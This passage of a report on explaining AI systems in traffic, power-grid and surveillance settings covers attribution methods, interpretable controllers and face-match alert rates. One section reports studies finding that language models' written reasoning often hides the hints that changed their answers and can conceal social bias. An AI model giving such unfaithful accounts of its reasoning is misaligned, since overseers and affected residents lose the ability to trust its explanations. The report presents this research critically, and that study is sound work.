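The measure was less useful for identifying which parts of the model mattered. The model has two layers that exchange information between detectors, one that processes past readings and one that produces the forecast. When Li and colleagues penalized the use of neighbours' data, the layer for past readings stopped using it first, which suggested that the forecast layer was more important. They then deleted layers and retrained the model. With half-hourly data, the average error was 124.3 vehicles an hour with both layers, 118.3 without the layer for past readings, 117.8 without the forecast layer, and 127.8 without either. The model needed only one of the two layers. Li and colleagues trained each version only once, so the small differences may be chance, but an engineer who trusted the built-in measure would have wrongly concluded that the forecast layer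 was essential.

### When explanations disagree

When there is no known answer, the easiest thing to check is whether explanations agree. On the real German load data, SHAPformer's explanations ranked the previous week's load as the most important input. The standard method, applied to the other neural network, put much more weight on the hour and the day of the week. The two networks were almost equally accurate. Hertel and colleagues think that each may have learned a different reasonable way to forecast, since a typical Tuesday can be predicted from the calendar or from last Tuesday's load.

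In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024), Wang, Ragodos and colleagues simulated 81 datasets and trained ten models on each. The models for each dataset were within three percentage points of one another in accuracy. In one dataset with 20 inputs, SHAP ranked the same input as the most important for one model and eleventh for another. A city that replaces its forecasting software with an equally accurate product could therefore get quite different explanations for the same forecasts.

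Wang and colleagues also compared SHAP and LIME explanations of the best model for each dataset with the formula behind the data. Both did well on average, and SHAP did better than LIME. In the worst cases, however, the correlation between SHAP's ranking of the inputs and the true ranking fell to about 0.5, and LIME was right about the direction of an input's effect only about half the time, no better than chance. Of the data's properties, correlated inputs contributed most to poor results, so these explanations may be less reliable for networks of neighbouring sensors, whose readings tend to be correlated.

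These tests measure whether an explanation is true of the world, not whether it matches what the model did. Of 181 business research papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 42.5% confused the two by treating explanations of a model as evidence about the real relationships in the data. An official would make the same mistake by reading "the heat added 45 megawatts" as a measurement of how residents use electricity, when it describes only how the model arrived at its forecast.

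A utility could train several models on the same data and distrust any explanation that changes from one to the next. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, when equally accurate models produced more similar SHAP rankings, those rankings tended to be closer to the truth (a correlation of 0.792). Agreement between the models' predictions was almost no help in judging the rankings (0.088). Tolay instead kept the model fixed and made small changes to the input.

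Comparisons between explanation methods are harder to interpret, because two methods can agree and both be wrong. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) avoids this problem by turning each method's explanations into a simple predictor and measuring how closely that predictor reproduces the original model's output. SHAP did best and LIME worst, with a gap of 0.258 in $R^2$, the share of variation in the model's output that a predictor accounts for. In *NVExplain* (2026), one SHAP method produced noisy scores for weather forecasts, while the paper's own method produced smooth ones. Smooth scores are easier to read, but they are not necessarily more accurate, because the model's behaviour may itself be irregular.

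Someone who controls a system can manipulate its explanations without changing its predictions. There is no accepted standard for judging whether an explanation is good enough. In *Shedding Light on Explainable AI*, Hu, Atta and colleagues (2026) reviewed 163 studies on maintaining railways, bridges and other transport infrastructure, and found no standard measures of interpretability and little testing of robustness in the field.

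### Using a model that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin proposes avoiding the problem by using interpretable models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Rudin argues that a post hoc explanation can't be completely faithful. If it were, it would be equivalent to the original model, and nobody would need the original. The explanation is therefore wrong in some cases, and the person relying on it can't tell which. Rudin also rejects the common belief that interpretable models have to be less accurate. When the inputs are meaningful measurements rather than raw pixels, Rudin expects a carefully built simple model to do about as well as a complex one in many cases.

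Wang and colleagues' ten equally accurate models lend this some support. If very different models can perform equally well on the same data, one that people can read may be among them. Li and colleagues' results also show that complexity doesn't always help, since deleting a layer did not make their half-hourly forecasts worse. But even without that layer, their model was a neural network that nobody could follow by hand.

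The usual reply is that accuracy suffers, and in Hertel and colleagues' load forecasts it suffered a lot.

| Method of forecasting the next week's load | Error (megawatts) |
|---|---|
| Repeating the previous week | 652.3 |
| Linear regression | 553.7 |
| XGBoost | 387.0 |
| SHAPformer | 265.9 |
| Standard Transformer (a kind of neural network) | 263.1 |

The errors are root mean squared errors, which give extra weight to large misses. Linear regression, the only interpretable model that learned from the data, had more than twice the error of the best neural network and was only 15% better than repeating last week's load. A grid operator with forecasts that poor would have to keep more generating capacity in reserve.

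But linear regression is a weak representative of interpretable models. It can't easily capture how cold weather raises demand while mild weather hardly affects it. A generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input, can do so and is still readable, but Hertel and colleagues didn't test one. Their results therefore rule out only a very simple interpretable model for this task. SHAPformer is a compromise. It isn't interpretable, but it gives exact SHAP values for groups of inputs, and its error is only about 1% higher.

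The acceptable loss of accuracy depends on the consequences of mistakes. The extra false alarms from Tolay's single decision tree, for example, would matter less to a utility whose staff can dismiss them quickly than to one that sends out a crew each time. Researchers have also built interpretable controllers for traffic signals. A city can ask bidders to test a good interpretable model alongside the complex one on the city's own data, to learn how much accuracy it would give up by choosing the interpretable model.

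### Reasons written by language models

Large language models can give reasons in ordinary sentences. *LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction* (2026) proposes a system in which a neural network forecasts queues and waiting times, and a language model adds recommendations, warnings and explanations of the signal's actions. The paper presents this system as more transparent than a black-box controller. However, other software still controls the lights, and the language model's text may be wrong about why that software changed the signal, or about the basis of the model's own recommendations.

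Researchers test a language model's stated reasons by changing the question and checking whether those reasons mention what changed the answer. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. In 2025, a team at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's mentioned it 39% of the time.

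*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights. The hints pointed to wrong answers, for example by attributing one to a Stanford professor. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. The models were least likely to acknowledge a hint that they had given the same answer before, doing so in 35.5% of cases.

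The percentages depend heavily on the method. Young used another AI model to judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint, and a different judging procedure raised the overall figure from 69.7% to 82.6%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its earlier result, possibly because Young's hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient, or the model had changed.

The final answer may matter more to a control room than the reasoning text, because operators are unlikely to read pages of reasoning. Young counted keywords and found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A city that stores only the final answer could lose the best evidence of why the system gave it.

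Planted hints are artificial, and a system can fail such tests while giving useful reasons in ordinary cases. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much explanations help in predicting a model's other answers. Eighteen language models answered questions about health, business and ethics and explained their answers. Other models then predicted how each would answer a similar question, with and without seeing its explanation. Seeing the explanation closed between 11 and 37% of the gap to perfect prediction, depending on the model. A rise in accuracy from 80 to 86%, for example, would close 30% of the gap. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones.

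Some explanations were so misleading that every predictor that read them got the model's next answer wrong. This happened in 5 to 15% of cases, including 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should drive straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) also found explanations that concealed the influence of social bias. In a system that ranks residents' requests or police alerts, such an explanation would make a biased decision look fair.

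Training can make the reasons a model states more accurate. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) counts an explanation as faithful if it mentions an added word or phrase when, and only when, it changed the decision. In two small models, training that rewarded faithful explanations raised the correlation between an addition's influence on the decision and whether the explanation mentioned it from near zero to as much as 0.664. The improvement carried over to new sets of questions, but only weakly, if at all, to other kinds of influence. For example, models trained on random added words learned little about disclosing the influence of a user's stated opinion.

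A city can also check individual reasons by changing the model's inputs. If a language model recommends a longer green light and gives a late bus as the reason, an engineer can delete the bus from the logged inputs and run the model again. If the model still recommends the longer green light, the bus was not necessary for the decision, and the stated reason was at best incomplete.

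## Explaining controllers of traffic signals and power grids

A traffic signal's decisions change the traffic it controls, whereas a demand forecast mostly leaves demand unchanged. When a signal holds a queue at red, the queue grows, the road beyond it empties, and the next decision starts from that new situation. Explaining a forecast means showing how the model turned its inputs into a number, but explaining a red light may also require saying what a green one would have caused a minute later, perhaps at another junction, and how the designers chose to count delay.

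### How a controller learns its policy

Reinforcement learning usually takes place in a simulator. At each step, the controller receives a description of the situation, called the state, and selects an action. A program then scores the result with a number called the reward. Training adjusts the control policy to maximize the total reward over the run.

Designers have to decide what goes into the state and the reward. *The Real Deal* (Chen, Fang and Sadeh, 2022), a review of learned signal control, reports that queue length appears in 38% of state descriptions and 30% of rewards, while vehicles' delay appears in 13% of rewards.

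A policy that maximized the reward of each step separately would work badly, because clearing one junction can jam the next. Many methods therefore estimate a Q-value, which includes later rewards:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\Pr(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl[r(s,a,s')+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\bigr]$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $a$ an action, $s'$ a state that may follow, and $r$ the reward for that step. The last term is the value of choosing the best actions from then on. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The controller selects the action with the highest Q-value. A neural network usually estimates these values, so an engineer who inspects the controller finds one number for each action but no list of the future events behind that number.

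### A red light that prevents a blockage

Suppose 30 vehicles are waiting at junction A, and the road from there to junction B is nearly full. If the signal at A turns green now, the 30 vehicles will stop across B and block 50 vehicles on the cross street for 40 seconds. Holding them at A for another 20 seconds avoids this. The hold adds 30 × 20 = 600 vehicle-seconds of delay and prevents 50 × 40 = 2,000, a net reduction of 1,400.

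Suppose a red light at junction A prevents a blockage near junction B that would have caught 50 vehicles. Drivers at A see only the red light. If the controller's inputs describe junction A alone, feature attribution can credit the decision only to those inputs, such as the queue and the time of day. The policy may have learned that releasing a long queue at this hour usually has bad results, but the scores won't show any connection to B. If the controller also used a detector on the road to B, that reading might get a high score, and an engineer would know where to look. The score still wouldn't show the blockage or how many vehicles it would have caught.

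The same traffic can also lead to the opposite decision if the designers choose a different discount factor. Suppose the blockage would come six decisions later. With a discount factor of 0.9, its penalty shrinks to 2,000 × 0.9⁶, or about 1,063, and the light stays red. With 0.8, it shrinks to about 524, less than the 600 for holding, and the light turns green. Both values are realistic. *Learning an Interpretable Traffic Signal Control Policy* (Ault, Hanna and Sharon, 2020) used 0.8 for low and medium traffic and 0.9 for heavy traffic, where clearing a queue requires planning further ahead.

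Changing what the reward counts can also reverse the decision. Suppose it counts people instead of vehicles, three of the 30 waiting vehicles are buses carrying 40 people each, and all other vehicles carry one person each. Holding the queue then delays 147 people.

| What the designers count | Cost of holding | Cost of releasing | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle-seconds, no discount | 600 | 2,000 | Hold |
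| Vehicle-seconds, discount factor 0.9 | 600 | 1,063 | Hold |
| Vehicle-seconds, discount factor 0.8 | 600 | 524 | Release |
| Person-seconds, no discount | 2,940 | 2,000 | Release |

To answer a complaint about this red light, an official therefore needs to know the reward and the discount factor as well as the inputs. Ordinary documentation can supply both if the vendor discloses them. The reward may also leave out some road users. According to Chen and colleagues' review, most simulations of learned signal control treat all cars as the same size and speed, although real signals also serve pedestrians, buses and ambulances.

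Researchers have adapted Shapley values to decisions with later effects. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) separate three things to explain: the action, the outcome that follows it, and the prediction of that outcome. Explaining the outcome is especially demanding because it requires the total future reward the controller would earn if it had to act without some of its inputs. Computing this exactly means solving a separate problem for every group of inputs in every state, which would be 262,144 problems per state for Kwesiga and colleagues' 18-input signal controller. Beechey and Şimşek train neural networks to approximate the answers, much as FastSHAP does for single predictions. But even accurate scores would only divide the future delay among the current inputs, without showing that 50 vehicles would have been stuck at B.

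*SPOTting the Future* (2026) addresses the problem by explaining what lies ahead. Its test case is a simulated junction where software recommends which traffic movements should get a green light, and an operator follows or overrides the advice. In a disruption scenario, its explanations revealed warning signs that SHAP missed when applied to one moment at a time. The scenario was designed to expose this weakness in SHAP, so it shows that the weakness exists but not how often an operator would encounter it.

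### Scores and decision trees for four junctions

In 2019, Rizzo, Vantini and Chawla pioneered the use of SHAP on learned signal controllers to relate traffic conditions to the controller's actions. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built on that work in *MARLens* with a visual tool for several junctions at once. They simulated a grid of four junctions where all traffic drove straight on. Every ten seconds, each junction gave green to either north–south or east–west traffic.

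Each junction had two neural networks, one of which chose the green signal based on the junction's own traffic. The other rated those choices during training, using data from all four junctions. The tool shows SHAP scores for both networks, imitates both with decision trees, diagrams each junction's influence on the others, and replays the simulated traffic.

In one case, junction A0 had similar numbers of vehicles in both directions, so its own queues gave no clear reason to favour either. The tree for the rating network pointed to the neighbouring junction A1, which was giving green to east–west traffic. An expert concluded that A0 did the same to avoid interrupting that flow. This is the kind of reason needed in the blockage example, but the network that chose the green received only A0's own traffic, so the situation at A1 could have affected the choice only indirectly, through what the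 network had learned in training.

Another expert used the tool to find a fault. Most traffic was running north–south, and a few east–west vehicles were stuck at junction B1. The trees showed that neither network's output depended on the stretch of road where those vehicles stood. The reward may explain this, because at each step a junction lost one point for every queued vehicle and two points for changing the lights, however long vehicles had waited. Leaving three cars stranded could therefore lose fewer points than stopping a busy road. The expert recommended adding waiting time to the reward or limiting how long one direction could stay green.

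Average figures can hide such faults. In the training run with the smallest loss of speed, some junctions gave green only to east–west traffic for the whole run. Those vehicles moved freely most of the time, which improved the average, while north–south traffic was jammed.

MARLens doesn't reduce the controllers' performance, because it leaves them unchanged. However, Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the trees agree with the networks they imitate. Six experts in signal control and machine learning, who had also helped define what the tool should do, found it useful, and ten traffic-engineering students gave it average scores above 5.7 out of 7 on every question. These results are opinions, and the evaluation didn't compare MARLens with another tool. The road network was also small, with four junctions and two choices at each, and diagrams of mutual influence would be much harder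 to read for 600 junctions.

### Signals that respond predictably to queues

Ault and colleagues restrict the policy itself so that it needs no separate explanation. Their controller calculates a priority score for every pair of movements that can safely have green together, and gives green to the pair with the highest score. Each traffic measurement $s_i$ must always affect a score $g$ in the same direction, so either $\partial g/\partial s_i\ge 0$ in every state or $\partial g/\partial s_i\le 0$ in every state. For example, if a longer queue raises a pair's score in some traffic conditions, it can never lower that score in others. An engineer can then explain a change of lights by saying which queues grew and which shrank.

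A simple version of the controller scores each direction of traffic by adding up weighted measurements. In one example, vehicles had built up in the eastbound left-turn lane, but westbound traffic kept its green light because it scored 22.53 against 19.31 for eastbound traffic. The largest contribution, 11.04, came from the speed of vehicles approaching in the westbound left-turn lane. If the eastbound lane is too short for such a queue, an engineer can raise the weight given to the queue. The queue contributed 5.32 points, so multiplying its weight by a little over 1.6 would have switched the lights. Engineers cannot make a comparable adjustment in a network with 45,000 weights.

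The full version, which had 352 adjustable numbers, was tested in a simulation of a junction in Murray, Utah, that handles more than 50,000 vehicles a day, using traffic counts from three days in 2019. The best practical training method cut delay by up to 19.4% compared with an actuated signal, though an unrestricted neural network did better. A slower search for good settings cut delay by up to 30%, about as much as the neural network. That search needed thousands of simulated days and tried some settings that never cleared the traffic, so no city could run it on a live junction.

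These results suggest that the restriction itself reduces performance only slightly at this junction, and that finding good settings quickly is the harder problem. The comparison may somewhat overstate the new controller's advantage, because it used the simulator's built-in actuated signal, which had a fixed order of movements and greens of up to 300 seconds. A carefully tuned signal might have narrowed the gap.

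A predictable response doesn't make 352 numbers easy to take in. The rule fixes the direction of each effect but doesn't ensure that the direction is sensible, so an engineer has to check. A policy that receives only its own junction's queues also can't detect that the next road is full, so it can't hold traffic back for that reason. A city could add that road's queue as another measurement. The controller could then respond to the full road, and the engineer could see why it held traffic.

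### Putting questions to a controller's records

Knowledge compilation turns a large set of logical statements into a form that a computer can query quickly. In *Explainability of Intelligent Transportation Systems using Knowledge Compilation*, Wollenstein-Betech, Muise and colleagues (2020) applied it to a learned controller for one simulated junction. They divided each approach into short cells, and the controller's only input was whether each cell held a vehicle. Every ten seconds, it chose one of four green settings.

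Researchers ran the trained controller through 100 simulations, recorded each situation with the action taken, and compiled the records. An engineer can then ask how likely an action is under given conditions, leaving all other conditions unspecified. The probability of giving straight-on east–west traffic a green light was 37.3% with no conditions specified, and 58.2% with a vehicle in the first cell of the eastern straight-on lanes. The engineer can also specify an action and ask what traffic usually accompanies it.

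The answers matched what the researchers expected, which is reassuring but doesn't show whether the method would reveal a fault. The basic percentage calculation counts each distinct combination of situation and action once, however often it occurred, so a result of 58.2% doesn't mean that the light was green 58.2% of the time.

The method works only on the controller's records, so it does not reduce the controller's performance. But the method requires yes-or-no inputs and a controller that always takes the same action in the same situation. Kwesiga and colleagues' controller takes in vehicle counts and outputs probabilities, so an engineer would first have to convert both, and poorly chosen cut-offs could hide the reason for a decision.

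### Controllers that write their reasons

Some recent controllers use a language model to choose which traffic lights turn green. Software describes the traffic in a prompt, and the model writes out its reasoning and its choice. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025), a review, reports that a version of GPT-4o-mini adapted to the task was 83% accurate at detecting and resolving traffic conflicts according to set rules at simulated junctions. With that error rate, such a model would need separate software to block unsafe choices.

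*DGLight* (2026) adapts a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights to control several junctions, and calls the resulting policy interpretable because it can give reasons in text. During training, a neural network that estimates Q-values guides the language model. The model's choice of which signal to turn green can therefore reflect that network's estimates of future traffic, even if the written reasons do not mention them. In the blockage example, a sentence such as "holding traffic because the next road is full" would sound right whether or not the full road had affected the choice.

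*A Dual Large Language Models Architecture with Herald Guided Prompts* (2025) describes a controller that sets green times to the second, but leaves use on real streets to future work. *Chat2SPaT* (2025) gives its language model a smaller role, helping engineers manage signal plans by chat. It notes that traffic agencies still use fixed timings most, largely because of cost and reliability. An engineer can read the finished signal plan before it takes effect, so the city doesn't have to rely on the model's account of its reasoning.

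### From simulation to the street

All the traffic signal results in this section come from simulations. In a 2022 review, Chen and colleagues wrote that they knew of no signal controller based on reinforcement learning that had ever been deployed. More recent work still describes street use as a goal. Cities such as San Anselmo already use AI controllers, but these may not rely on reinforcement learning, because a system can use AI to detect vehicles or simulate traffic without a policy learned by trial and reward.

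The size of the benefit is also less certain than many papers suggest. Ault and colleagues cite earlier work in which learned control cut delay by up to 73% compared with fixed timings. Kwesiga and colleagues point out that many studies make this comparison even though actuated signals are the prevailing practice. A city might accept an unreadable controller for a 73% improvement but not for a 19% improvement.

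Simulations leave out some causes that an explanation of real traffic signals would have to cover. Detectors miss vehicles, and messages between junctions arrive late or not at all. If junction A held its queue because of an outdated message that the road to junction B was full, an accurate explanation of the policy would still misrepresent the traffic. A log would have to record which data arrived and when. It should also record any safety rule that overrode the policy, such as a minimum green time that kept a light from changing regardless of the neural network's output.

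Many studies also simplify the road network. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) uses real traffic patterns and realistic timing limits, but it covers only one junction and so leaves out effects on neighbouring ones. An explanation method that works there hasn't been tested on the problem in the blockage example.

Research on explaining learned controllers in general has similar gaps. *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications* (Hickling, Zenati and colleagues, 2022) found that video games were the most common testing ground. An earlier review it discusses found that most demonstrations used simple models or didn't scale up, testing was limited, and explanations often contained too much information.

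### Showing grid operators the consequences

A grid operator has to keep power lines from overloading. It can pay power plants to change their output, which is called redispatching, or reroute power by changing connections at substations, which is called switching and costs much less. Switching is difficult because there are so many options. Even a small test grid with 14 substations has 203 different switching actions after duplicates are removed, and each can affect lines elsewhere.

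*Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) describes how control rooms worked at the French grid operator RTE. Operators watched dozens of screens, came up with remedies mostly from experience, and tested them by hand in a simulator. The software assessed one moment at a time, so operators had to work out the longer-term effects themselves. They already judged an action by its simulated consequences, and an AI assistant can explain its suggestions by showing them the same kind of consequences.

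*Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues, 2023) describes such an assistant, built for a simulated grid with 118 substations and 186 lines. The assistant monitors the grid, and when a line is about to overload, it searches through actions and sequences of actions. It then gives the operator a ranked list of suggestions with the predicted effect of each on the grid, including whether the grid would survive losing another component. The operator can test any suggestion in the simulator before confirming one. The assistant produces its suggestions in less than three seconds, and operators usually have between a few minutes and several hours to act.

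This kind of explanation gives the predicted later effects of each action. For the signal at junction A, it would show 600 vehicle-seconds of delay for holding the queue and 2,000 for releasing it. San Anselmo's controller already simulates traffic before it selects a plan, so a city could in principle store those predictions and use them to answer complaints. The predictions wouldn't show how the software chose its shortlist, but an operator choosing between two actions may not need to know that.

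The operator can also see and change the weights on the assistant's aims, using a setting that runs from 0 (redispatching only) to 1 (switching only). For day-ahead plans, the middle setting required 20% as much redispatching as the redispatching-only setting and 57% as much switching as the switching-only setting, and left less than half a percent of the original congestion. In the signal controllers, the weights are fixed in the reward during training, where an operator can't see them.

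Simulated consequences are only as reliable as the forecast behind them. Fuxjäger and colleagues drew up plans that used only switching, then changed the wind power by 10% across the grid, or raised it by 25% in one half and lowered it by 25% in the other. More than three quarters of the actions still reduced congestion compared with doing nothing. A small share made it much worse, causing overloads that the researchers call potentially disastrous. An operator who saw a single predicted outcome couldn't tell these actions from the safe ones, so the assistant should also show what happens if the forecast is wrong. The researchers were considering adding such a check.

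Simulating the effects of actions before choosing one can improve both a controller's performance and the explanation of its choices. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) compared controllers on the simulated grid with 14 substations. The best controller that simulated sequences of actions kept the grid running for 98.43% of the test period on average, compared with 91.80% for the best one that only reacted to the current state. Reactive controllers have no explicit way to evaluate an action's later effects, which matters when one overloaded line can bring down others. The simulations also leave a record of the alternatives tried, which could help answer why the software didn't choose a different action. *Why Reinforcement Learning in Energy Systems Needs Explanations* (Butt and Schäfer, 2024) includes that among the questions a full explanation should answer.

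None of these studies reports a trial in a working control room. RTE contributed a design for an assistant. Fuxjäger and colleagues' prototype runs on a simulated grid, and they write that it is "still a long way to a real control room". The 2026 comparison used an even smaller grid, while real transmission networks have thousands of connection points. Control rooms have long used simulators, though. Marot and colleagues also warn that operators who follow persuasive recommendations may gradually lose the expertise they need when the software fails.

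Some grid decisions must be made too quickly for a person to review an AI's recommendation. Butt and Schäfer give the example of stabilizing voltage and frequency in an emergency. In such cases, an explanation would mainly help investigators find out afterwards what went wrong.

### A battery controller and its readable copy

The clearest measurement of what a readable copy can lose comes from a single building. In *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings*, Butt, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained controllers to charge and discharge the battery of an office building with solar panels on a German research campus. They used three months of measurements from 2024 and kept a fifth for testing. The controllers never ran the real battery.

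The best controller, which used a method called A2C, gained 568.49 euros compared with the building's existing control. It often charged the battery at night, when demand was low, so the building would buy less electricity in the morning, a delayed benefit like that of the red light at junction A.

To explain the controller, the team fitted a decision tree with at most five levels to its actions, which they had simplified to charging, discharging and idling. The tree is easy to follow. It discharges the battery when the charge exceeds 90%, and otherwise checks inputs such as the current price and the price forecast for half an hour ahead. But when the tree ran the battery in the controller's place, it gained only 29.34 euros, about 5% of the controller's gain. The tree had lost much of the controller's ability to prepare for later prices, so a manager who took it as a full account of the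 controller would be badly misled.

Butt and colleagues rejected SHAP because a controller's decisions depend on sequences of states and actions, which they argue makes SHAP's scores unstable. Instead, they removed one input at a time, retrained the controller and compared the gains. They did the same for a controller trained with PPO, another learning method. They didn't test whether SHAP's scores were unstable for their own controller, and Beechey and Şimşek's work shows that other researchers think Shapley values can be adapted.

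| Input removed before training | Gain with A2C (euros) | Gain with PPO (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 568.49 | 222.94 |
| Battery charge level | −294.26 | −368 |
| Current electricity price | 31.03 | 310 |
| Humidity | 32.5 | 342.13 |
| Current demand | 591 | 436 |

The charge level matters, since both controllers lost money without it. The other results are hard to interpret. Removing the price nearly eliminated A2C's gain but increased PPO's. Removing humidity produced the same pattern, although humidity has no obvious connection with the value of stored electricity. Some of these differences may come from chance in training. The test also trains a new controller each time an input is removed, so it measures how well a controller can learn without that input, not how much the original controller relied on it for a particular decision.

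The tree may still be useful as a controller. It did slightly better than the building's existing control, and anyone can check its rules before it controls the battery. The building's owner would give up about 539 euros over the test data for a controller that needs no separate explanation.

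## Explaining camera alerts and face matches

A camera system's inputs are pixels, rather than named quantities such as a battery controller's price and charge. Software turns the pixels into an alert in several steps, and anyone asking why an alert appeared has to find out which step, if any, went wrong.

### From a face to an alert

Live face recognition finds the faces in a video frame, then crops and straightens each one. A neural network converts each cropped face into a list of numbers, often several hundred, called an embedding. Training adjusts the network so that photos of the same person produce more similar lists than photos of different people do. The individual numbers don't correspond to recognizable features such as the width of a nose or the distance between the eyes, so a person can't interpret an embedding by reading it.

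The software then compares the embedding with one for every photo on a watchlist, the list of people the police are looking for. A common measure is cosine similarity:

$$s(a,b)=\frac{\sum_k a_k b_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k a_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k b_k^2}}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the two embeddings, and $a_k$ and $b_k$ are their $k$-th numbers. Suppose embeddings had only three numbers, and the watchlist embedding was (2, 1, 2). A passer-by whose embedding was (2, 2, 1) would score 8/9, or 0.89, and one whose embedding was (2, −2, 1) would score 4/9, or 0.44. If the police had set the threshold at 0.6, only the first passer-by would trigger an alert.

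South Wales Police used a system of this kind, called AFR Locate. *Biometrics and automated facial recognition*, a post on the legal blog barnoldlaw (2020), quotes a court summary of how it worked. The software automatically deleted any face that matched nobody on the watchlist. When it found a match, it alerted the person in charge, usually a police officer, who compared the two pictures and decided whether to act.

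Detectives also search stored photos, and these searches often return a ranked list of candidates instead of a single alert. Michael King, a biometrics expert, told the New Jersey Supreme Court in *State v. Tybear Miles* (Fasciale, 2026) that police may set a low threshold so that the list is always full. A search can therefore return ten candidates even if the person in the photo isn't in the database. King also pointed out that the scores measure similarity on a scale specific to each system, not statistical confidence. A score of 0.89 from one product may be weaker evidence than 0.7 from another.

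### How often an alert is right

Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera and 10 of them are on the watchlist. The software detects 90% of those 10, which gives 9 true alerts. It also raises a false alert for 1 in 10,000 of the other 99,990 people, which gives about 10 false ones. An alert is then right in 9 cases out of 19, or about 47% of the time, although the software wrongly flags almost nobody. In general, the share of alerts that are right is

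$$\frac{dp}{dp+f(1-p)}$$

where $p$ is the share of passers-by who are on the watchlist, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alert rate.

| Situation, with 100,000 people scanned | True alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 on the watchlist | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| 1 on the watchlist | 0.9 | 10 | 8% |
| 100 on the watchlist | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 10 on the watchlist, stricter threshold (detects 80%, 1 false alert in 100,000) | 8 | 1 | 89% |

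A longer watchlist also produces more false alerts, because the software compares every face with every entry. If the police doubled the list and none of the added people passed the camera, false alerts would rise from 10 to about 20, and only 31% of alerts would be right.

The officer's check can improve these figures. An officer who dismissed 8 of the 10 false alerts and kept all 9 true ones would be right in 9 of 11 stops, or 82%. One who trusted the software and dismissed only 2 false alerts would be right in 9 of 17, or 53%. Anything displayed beside the alert can affect this accuracy by making the officer check more or less carefully.

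### What a heat map adds

A heat map colours the parts of an image that contributed most to the output. One way to make it is to cover a small patch, run the model again and record how far the score falls. If the similarity score falls from 0.89 to 0.60 when the eyes are covered and to 0.85 when the chin is covered, the map assigns 0.29 to the eyes and 0.04 to the chin. GradCAM, the fast method that Jethani and colleagues timed, avoids these repeated runs.

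The map can help an officer catch some mistakes. If the brightest area is a cap or a background poster, the officer has good reason to distrust the match. However, covering part of a face creates an unusual input, as other removal tests do.

A heat map doesn't show how likely a match is to be right. If a stranger's eyes resemble a wanted person's, the map can highlight them just as brightly as it would the wanted person's own. The map depends only on the images and the model, but the chance of a correct match depends on who else walked past. The same pair of photos would produce the same map in the first three rows of the table, even though the share of correct alerts ranged from 8% to 90%.

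Past results are better evidence of that chance. If officers recorded the outcome of every alert, the screen could show that 95 of the last 200 alerts from this camera were right. That figure would still be an average over many faces, and it would go out of date when the police changed the threshold or the watchlist.

### Number plates

A plate reader finds the plate in an image, reads its characters and checks them against a list of wanted vehicles. If it reads each character correctly 99.5% of the time, and errors are independent, it reads a seven-character plate correctly about 96.6% of the time (0.995⁷). Most misread plates will match nothing on the list, so these errors cause more missed vehicles than false alerts.

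An officer can check a plate reading against the photo, without a heat map. French readers capture the plate number, the vehicle and any occupants, according to an amendment tabled in France's Assemblée nationale. But a photo can't show whether the list is up to date. If the owner has recovered a stolen car and nobody has removed the entry, the police stop the wrong person even though the reader read the plate correctly. The driver needs to know who added the entry, when and why.

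That may be hard to trace across a large network. Chatellier (2026), in *Flock, l’entreprise de surveillance au cœur des controverses aux Etats-Unis*, describes 120,000 interconnected cameras that American police forces use through one company, and reports that cases of misuse multiplied in 2026. In France, a new law lets the authorities keep plate data for a year and lets intelligence services analyse vehicles' movements with algorithms, according to *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) by La Quadrature du Net, a digital-rights group that opposes such surveillance. Checking whether a vehicle's movements over several months form a suspicious pattern is much harder than checking a plate number against a photo.

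### Crowds and abandoned objects in France

Software that flags crowds or abandoned objects combines a neural network with rules that people set. The network detects people, bags and vehicles in the image. The rules specify which part of the image to monitor and what triggers an alert, for example more than ten people at a density above five per square metre, or a suitcase with nobody beside it for a minute. Staff can read the rules, but they can't see how the network classified a dark shape as a suitcase.

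France tested such software around the 2024 Olympics under a law that excluded face recognition. The official evaluation, the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), covers tests by the Paris police, the railway company SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP and the city of Cannes. The first three used software from Wintics, and Cannes used a product from Videtics. In RATP's tests during the Olympics, accuracy depended heavily on the task.

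| RATP alerts during the Olympics | Correct detections | False detections | Share correct | Useful to staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person in a forbidden area | 1,222 | 324 | 79% | 11 |
| Dense crowd | 305 | 41 | 88% | 1 |
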